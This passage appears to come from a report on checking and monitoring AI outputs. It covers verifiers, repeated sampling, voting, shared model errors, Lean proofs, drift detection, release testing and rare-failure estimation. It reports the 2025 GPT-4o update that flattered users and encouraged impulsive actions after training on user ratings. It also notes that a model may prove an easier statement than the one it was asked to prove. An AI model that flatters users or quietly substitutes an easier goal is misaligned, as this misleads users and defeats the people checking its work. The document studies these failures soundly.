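A verifier accepts or rejects an output before anyone uses it. How far people can trust an accepted output depends on the verifier and on how many of the candidates were right to begin with:

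share of accepted answers that are right = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

Here r is the share of candidates that are right, T is the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and F is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. When T is 95%, F is 5% and r is 50%, accepted right answers make up 47.5% of all candidates and accepted wrong answers make up 2.5%, so 95% of accepted answers are right. If r is only 10%, those figures are 9.5% and 4.5%, and about 68% of accepted answers are right.

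The refund assistant starts from 95% accuracy, so the same verifier would pass 9,025 right decisions and 25 wrong ones a day. That means 99.7% of the decisions it passed would be right. It would also reject 950 decisions a day, half of them right, and employees would have to look at those.

### Why repeated sampling stops helping

If a verifier rejects an answer, the system can try again until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why this can raise accuracy only so far. Trying again does not make the verifier better at spotting wrong answers, so some answers that pass are wrong however many attempts the system makes.

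Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Suppose a system makes N independent attempts at a task and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Then:

chance of submitting a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted. The ceiling, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. The table applies the formula to a task that the system gets right on a tenth of attempts, with the same 95% and 5% verifier:

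| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% | 31% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 68% | 32% | 0% |

When tasks differ in difficulty, answers accepted on later attempts are also more likely to be wrong than those accepted on earlier ones. Suppose a system is right on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 1% of attempts at hard ones. With this verifier, 99% of accepted answers to easy tasks are right, but only 16% of accepted answers to hard tasks are. Nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted answer after one or two attempts, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks.

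Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short programming tasks, using each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. They counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each faulty one as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when the cost of running the model was set to zero. When the loss was high enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

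Weaker models' accepted programs were more often faulty. Yet Iyengar reports that, on the same benchmark, the original tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, although its wrong programs are harder to catch. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, a weak one is right 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs would be correct, against 88% of the weak model's. Even with unlimited attempts, the weak model would then be less reliable than a single unchecked run of the strong one, which is right 90% of the time.

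Adding more verifiers has the same weakness as adding more voters. Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight model judges on answers to MATH-500 questions and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The answers came from old Llama models, and the judges' error rates may be different on answers from newer models.

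A verifier can lower accuracy if the system has only one attempt. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software faults on a single run, but 25.1% after a verifier model filtered its fixes, because the verifier rejected some that worked.

### A million steps without an error

Voting is most useful when a system applies it to each small step, before a mistake can spoil the rest of a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made them all correctly.

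MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a language model. It keeps requesting answers for that move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case, then:

chance of completing s steps = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per vote, a system with no voting would have practically no chance of finishing. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

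Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, and required a lead of three votes. Each move therefore took at least three calls, for a total of more than 3.1 million. Few moves needed more, so the first three calls per move accounted for nearly all the cost. At a tenth of a cent per call, the total would be about $3,100. They estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. A stronger reasoning model could have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because each call was much more expensive.

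Several conditions made this possible:

- **A known plan.** Every prompt contained a complete strategy for the puzzle, along with the previous move and the current position of the disks. In Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company behind MAKER describes its focus as "flawless execution of a known plan".
- **Tiny steps with one exact answer.** The software could count votes by checking whether two answers were identical. If each call had covered several moves, the cost would have grown exponentially with the number of moves per call.
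- **Mostly unrelated errors.** In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice.
- **A filter for confused answers.** MAKER discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain.

One move still needed 18 votes, for no obvious reason. If the model had preferred a wrong answer on any move, the run would probably have failed, and a million-step task has many moves where that could happen. Most work also lacks a ready-made strategy. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents vote on how to divide up multiplication problems as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

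The retailer's assistant settles 60% of 40-step wholesale disputes correctly. By the formula, requiring a lead of three votes at every step would raise that share to 99.99%. But if the assistant misreads a contract the same way each time, the wrong reading will win the vote.

### Tests, sources and second opinions

Other safeguards bring in something besides another attempt at the same answer:

| Safeguard | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
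|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | The output passed on the cases tested | Cases that nobody tested |
| Retrieval with source checking | A source supports the statement | The source, or something left out |
| Review by a second model | Another model found no error | Errors that both models make |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The statement or the assumptions |

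Executable tests are easy to repeat and give a definite result, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. Stroebl and colleagues describe a program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. The retailer can write tests that block refunds larger than the order's price or second refunds for the same item, but it has no simple way to test whether a customer's account of a damaged parcel is true.

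With retrieval, a system searches for documents and bases its answer on what it finds. A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document, but a person or a model has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The source could also be out of date, and an accurate quotation from last year's refund policy would still pass the program's check.

Statements that something is absent are harder to check, because there is no passage to quote. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four AI systems that searched company filings for thresholds in debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans. Other language models then checked a sample of the filings by reading them in full. When all four systems had flagged a threshold, the checking models confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. When all four had found none, they were wrong about 5% of the time,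 or about 1% under a narrower definition of a threshold. Under the broader definition, all four systems missed the threshold in an estimated one in eight filings that contained one. The checking models may have missed some too.

None of the shared misses in the sample was a clause that the systems had received but overlooked. This suggests that the misses came from the text the systems were given or from how they interpreted the task. If so, a fifth system with the same inputs and instructions would probably not have helped.

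How much a second model adds depends on its accuracy and on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If two models each decide 5% of refund requests wrongly and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 25 requests a day. With a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on 196.

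Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family when they used one kind of probe to read the models' judgements of true and false claims. For pairs from different families it was 0.26, which would reduce the retailer's shared errors to about 150 a day. The benefit was much smaller in the researchers' own tests, where both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families. The models in these tests had higher error rates than the retailer's assistant, so more of the overlap came from chance, and accuracy varied widely between pairs. A retailer choosing a reviewer should therefore consider its accuracy as well as who made it.

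Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the false one. This gives only a minimum rate of shared error, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

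### What a proof in Lean settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, a complete proof that passes shows that the formal statement follows from its axioms.

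Proof checkers remove the ceiling on repeated sampling. Stroebl and colleagues class them as verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, so every accepted answer is right, however rare right answers are. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on one attempt in 1,000. In 1,000 attempts it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which the checker will accept. If the verifier instead accepted 95% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, fewer than 2% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

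The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose the retailer wants a proof that refunds never exceed the price of an order, and an engineer writes the statement as "price minus refund is never less than zero". If the amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction never goes below zero, so 40 minus 4,000 equals 0. The statement is then true for every refund, including one of $4,000 on a $40 order, and the kernel would accept a proof that does nothing to limit refunds. The correct statement is "the refund is less than or equal to the price".

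Someone who understands what the proof is for therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof adds no unwanted axioms. They do not have to check the proof's steps, which are often much longer. This reading matters most when a model wrote both the statement and the proof, because the model may have proved something easier than what was asked.

A proof about software also depends on its description of the world. The retailer could prove that its payment program never refunds more than the recorded price, but this would not show that the recorded price is right. The proof could not show that the assistant has understood a customer's message either, because "understood" has no formal definition for Lean to check.

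## Monitoring a system after release

Tests and proofs describe a system as it was when someone checked it. After release, its error rate can drift because the requests change or because someone changes the system. In older machine learning systems, drift usually came from changes in the inputs or in how they related to the right answers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* adds other sources for language models, including changes to the tools they use and to the rules for when they refuse.

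### The monitoring loop

For the refund assistant, monitoring is a loop of six steps:

1. The retailer logs each request, what the assistant did, and which model version, instructions and server it used.
2. It picks a sample of the day's decisions.
3. An employee grades them against the written policy.
4. The retailer compares the error rate with a baseline, the rate in an earlier period when the assistant worked acceptably.
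5. If the difference exceeds a limit set in advance, a named person gets an alarm.
6. Engineers roll back to the previous version and then look for the cause.

Rolling back helps only if a change to the system caused the problem. In the earlier example of December disputes, the error rate rises from 5% to 9% although the assistant has not changed. The retailer would see this by calculating the error rate separately for each kind of request, and it could send disputes to employees until it had a better version of the assistant.

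### Detecting a rise from 5% to 6%

A one-point rise in the error rate adds 100 wrong decisions a day, which cost $4,000. To detect it, the retailer has to grade this many decisions in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. As before, the chance of a false alarm is 5% and the chance of detecting a real rise is 80%. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,150. Larger rises are much cheaper to detect:

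| Error rate rises from 5% to | Graded decisions in each period | Cost of grading each period | Daily cost of the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8,150 | $24,450 | $4,000 |
| 7% | 2,210 | $6,630 | $8,000 |
| 10% | 430 | $1,290 | $20,000 |
| 15% | 140 | $420 | $40,000 |

If months of grading have already established a baseline error rate of almost exactly 5%, grading about 3,900 new decisions is enough to detect a rise to 6%.

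A retailer that ran this comparison every week would get two or three false alarms a year. It would also lose evidence, because each week's comparison ignores any small rise that fell short of the limit in earlier weeks. Change-point detection instead accumulates evidence that the error rate has changed at some unknown moment. A standard version, the cumulative sum chart, keeps a running total. To watch for a rise from 5% to 6%, the retailer adds ln(0.06/0.05), or 0.182, for each wrong decision and subtracts 0.0106 for each right one, but never lets the total fall below zero. With 500 graded decisions a day and an alarm at a total of 5, it would get a false alarm roughly once a year and detect the rise after about eight days on average.

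### Choosing which decisions to grade

A random sample gives an unbiased error rate, but the employee spends 95% of the time grading correct decisions. Risk-weighted sampling concentrates on decisions more likely to be wrong. The assistant errs on 21% of requests where its confidence is low, which make up a fifth of the total, and on 1% of the rest. If the employee grades 500 decisions from each group, the sample will include about 110 errors, compared with 50 in a random sample of 1,000.

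The raw error rate in this sample is 11%, so the retailer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of requests to recover the overall rate of 5%. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 1,830 random checks.

The retailer should always check some of the decisions the assistant is confident about, because the assistant could go on confidently applying an old refund policy after the policy had changed. Large refunds should also get extra checks, however confident the assistant is, because a random sample of 500 decisions a day would include only one in 20 of them.

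### What cheaper signals can replace

A model judge can do much of the monitoring. With the judge described earlier, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% lowers the share of decisions it accepts from 92.2% to 91.4%. Detecting that fall takes about 20,400 judged decisions in each period, or two days of requests, and no work by employees. But people still have to grade a sample to find out how much the error rate has risen and whether the judge itself has changed.

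Fixed test cases are cheaper still. The retailer can rerun the same requests every night and have a program compare the decisions with the correct ones. As in the earlier paired comparison of two versions, about 1,090 requests can reveal a one-point fall in accuracy if few results change. Marking them costs about $3,300 once, and each rerun costs $55. A fall in accuracy on these cases shows that the system has changed. If accuracy falls on live requests but holds steady on the fixed cases, the requests have probably changed. Fixed cases cannot reveal failures on kinds of request they don't include.

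A company that rents its model from a provider may also want to know when the provider changes it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a very cheap test for this. They send a model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods. They shuffle the results between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

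Sampling a model's outputs hourly to detect changes costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 and $332 for two existing methods. It also distinguished altered models from unaltered ones more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.67 and 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 models on providers' live services for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, or about 1.2 per model per year.

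The test can show that a model has changed, but not whether its answers have become worse. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the test requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a customer sees only the text of the answers.

Complaints cost nothing to collect. Suppose half of the assistant's 500 daily errors are wrong refusals, and a fifth of those customers complain. If both kinds of error grow in proportion, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% lifts complaints from 350 to 420 a week, a larger increase than chance usually produces. But customers who receive money they were not owed have no reason to complain, so complaints would not reveal a fault that only made the assistant too generous. Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to the assistant's errors,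 such as late parcels.

An override, in which an employee reverses the assistant's decision, can reveal either kind of error. But overrides occur only for decisions that an employee reviews, and their number falls if employees stop reviewing carefully.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

In a gradual release, a small group of users, called a canary, gets a new version before everyone else. If the retailer sends a random 5% of requests to a new version that turns out to have a 15% error rate, the version makes 50 extra wrong decisions a day instead of the 1,000 it would make in a full release. Grading about 140 decisions from each version is usually enough to reveal the fault. Both versions handle requests on the same days, so a seasonal change cannot explain the difference.

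Small faults take much longer to find. At 500 requests a day, the new version would take more than two weeks to handle the 8,150 requests needed to detect a one-point rise.

### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three overlapping faults degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025:

| Fault | What happened | Models affected |
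|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From August 5, some requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | From August 25, a misconfiguration sometimes made nonsensical tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Dropped tokens | From late August, a fault in a compiler could remove the most probable token from consideration | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

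Misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many messages misrouted, because after one request went to the wrong server, a user's later requests were likely to go there too. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and on Amazon's it affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

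An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, and they added the workaround. They removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed the compiler fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

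Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups, but these did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mix of symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

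The early misrouting was hard to detect, as the sample-size formula shows. Anthropic did not publish error rates for normal and misrouted requests, but suppose they were 5% and 25%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises by only 0.16 points, and detecting that takes about 295,000 graded requests in each period. With 16% misrouted, it takes about 940 in each period. If the logs record which kind of server handled each request, engineers can compare the two kinds directly, using about 46 graded requests from each. At first, a test request sent every hour would have reached a wrong server only about once in five days.

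Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the misconfiguration and replaced the faulty approximate search for likely tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It built evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and committed to running quality checks continuously on the live service. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

### An update that users liked

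Anthropic's tests were too noisy to show a real decline. In April 2025, OpenAI's measurements were wrongly favourable for an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

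The update had looked good on OpenAI's test sets, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the test results, which it later called the wrong decision. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

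OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

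The retailer would run the same risk if it judged its assistant by customer ratings, because customers would probably give excellent ratings to an assistant that approved every refund.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had another documented decline in 2026, this time in the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

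- **Less reasoning by default.** From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used medium instead of high reasoning effort, to shorten long waits. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results.
- **Lost reasoning.** On March 26 engineers made the software clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Engineers fixed it on April 10.
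- **A word limit.** From April 16 to 20, an instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100.

The bug went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. They needed more than a week of investigation to find the cause. The word limit passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one test.

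As in 2025, Anthropic found the problems through user reports. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled subscriptions, and that an executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The service that gives outside developers direct access to the models was unaffected, so tests of that service alone would have missed the problems. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. For changes that might make the tool less capable, it is adding a waiting period and a gradual release. More of its staff will also use the public version.

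*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and found smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large cause.

### How well organisations monitor

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is an academic study based on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. It analysed the 86 surveyed systems that were already in use or on trial. Of the deployed systems, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate outputs. Three-quarters of teams used A/B tests or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks. Some kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. The researchers recruited respondents partly through their own networks and sought out successful deployments, so ordinary practice may be worse.

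Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 56% could not measure the quality of their AI agents' output. While 85% considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% said they could reliably catch it. In 38% of cases, the organisation had not decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. Splunk benefits if companies feel poorly equipped, and the 58% figure is self-reported and could be too high.

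VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 self-selected readers and panel members in August 2026. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% reported that at least one feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers within the past year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The 61% is a share of respondents, not of features, so a company that released 100 features counts the same as one that released two.

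Official guidance is also at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring as "nascent". It lists drift detection among the unsolved problems.

### Reviewers who stop noticing errors

Much of this monitoring depends on people who read outputs, and people may become less watchful as errors become rarer. In laboratory search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise while the agents work.

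*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled, artificial checking tasks. There is little evidence from real workplaces, so it is uncertain how quickly a reviewer's attention declines as an AI system improves.

Even a moderate decline in the share of errors a reviewer catches would matter. Suppose an employee who checks every refund decision catches 90% of errors when the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, but only 70% when it is wrong 1% of the time. The assistant makes a fifth as many mistakes in the second case, but the number the employee misses falls only from 50 a day to 30.

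Lapses can also hide drift. If the error rate rises from 5% to 6% while the employee's catch rate falls from 90% to 75%, the employee will report an error rate of 4.5% in both periods. The retailer can measure the catch rate by mixing decisions it knows are wrong into the employee's queue. With 200 such decisions, a measured catch rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points.

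## Showing that serious failures are rare enough for release

Monitoring finds failures only after they have affected customers. If a failure is serious enough, the retailer needs evidence before release that it will almost never happen. Suppose the retailer defines a serious failure as paying more than $1,000 to a customer who was owed nothing, and will release the refund assistant only if this happens on fewer than one request in 100,000. At 10,000 requests a day, that limit still allows an average of almost one serious failure every ten days.

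### The rule of three

If each run has an independent chance p of a serious failure, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table uses the retailer's costs of $0.05 for each run and $3 for each check by an employee:

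| Limit on serious failures | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $9,150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $915,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $91.5 million |

A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. A system that fails a third as often has a 37% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The retailer can instead plan a longer test in which some failures are allowed. If there is one failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the test needs 474,000 runs. Allowing two failures requires 630,000. The retailer has to choose the length in advance, because a tester who keeps extending a failed test will eventually pass some bad systems.

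The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, that failures are independent, and that the grader notices every serious failure. If the grader notices only half of them, the true bound is twice as high. Failures caused by fraud are not independent, because a customer who finds a message that wins an undeserved refund will probably use it again.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

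Some industries set far stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

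Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They did this for six experimental programs and found that the last bug they would need to fix to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more versions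 fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But an experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent, much like the shared errors of language models. A test long enough to prove independence at these rates would be as impractical as testing the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no other information, they derive:

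chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000.

Evidence other than testing can raise confidence in a system's reliability, but only modestly. By one of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, if a company's development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the chance that the next one will be too is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be, which is far too high when the aim is to rule out one failure in a billion hours. A proof that a system is correct can also contain errors or describe the world wrongly. Combining track record, proof and testing supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but they judge that it still falls far short of such targets.

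These arguments concern systems that run continuously, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs and they can test it much faster than real time. The refund assistant is closer to this kind of system because it handles separate requests and the retailer can run thousands at once. The retailer would run out of money or realistic requests before it ran out of time.

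In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about whatever judges the results then limit what these tests can show. If the retailer's grader cannot recognise a forged receipt, a billion clean runs will not reveal how often the assistant accepts one. They also explain that the lowest failure rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence, although their work is commonly misread as saying that no software can ever be shown to fail less than about once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

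### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies these calculations to self-driving cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven as the benchmark. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

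Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
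| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

The reduction in serious crashes is too large to be due to chance. Even with only three such crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, if we treat the human rate as exact.

Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found lower crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

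The data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, though this is a rough comparison because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed.

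The comparisons have other limits. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and its main cities get almost no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not measure Waymo against a careful driver. Waymo also pools results from many software versions. A good record for past versions is only indirect evidence about the next one, and a new version would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to build a comparable record.

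A fleet can also have an excellent overall crash rate despite a specific, dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The company reported no collisions, but it issued a software recall in late 2025. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026).

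### Sampling where failures are likely

Testers can learn more from each run by looking where failures are likely. In importance sampling, they draw outputs from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failures

where n is the number of samples, p(x) is the probability that the real model writes output x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered version does. Suppose a model responds to a certain request with a harmful answer once in a million runs, and an altered version does so once in ten. If the altered version is 100,000 times as likely to write each harmful answer, each one counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 100 harmful answers, giving an estimate of one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to produce a single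 example.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method with deliberately unsafe versions of a model. The weakness of this approach is that an unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original model. If it rarely writes the original model's most likely harmful answer, most samples will miss that answer and the estimate will usually be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore stresses the need to find the failures that the original model is most likely to produce.

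Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have the original model write many answers in stages, so they don't need an altered version. At intervals, they use the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in a failure, and devote more of the remaining runs to those. In their experiments, this was more efficient than ordinary sampling.

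These methods estimate how often a model fails on the inputs that testers give it, so they miss any dangerous kind of request that nobody thought to include.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a smaller test

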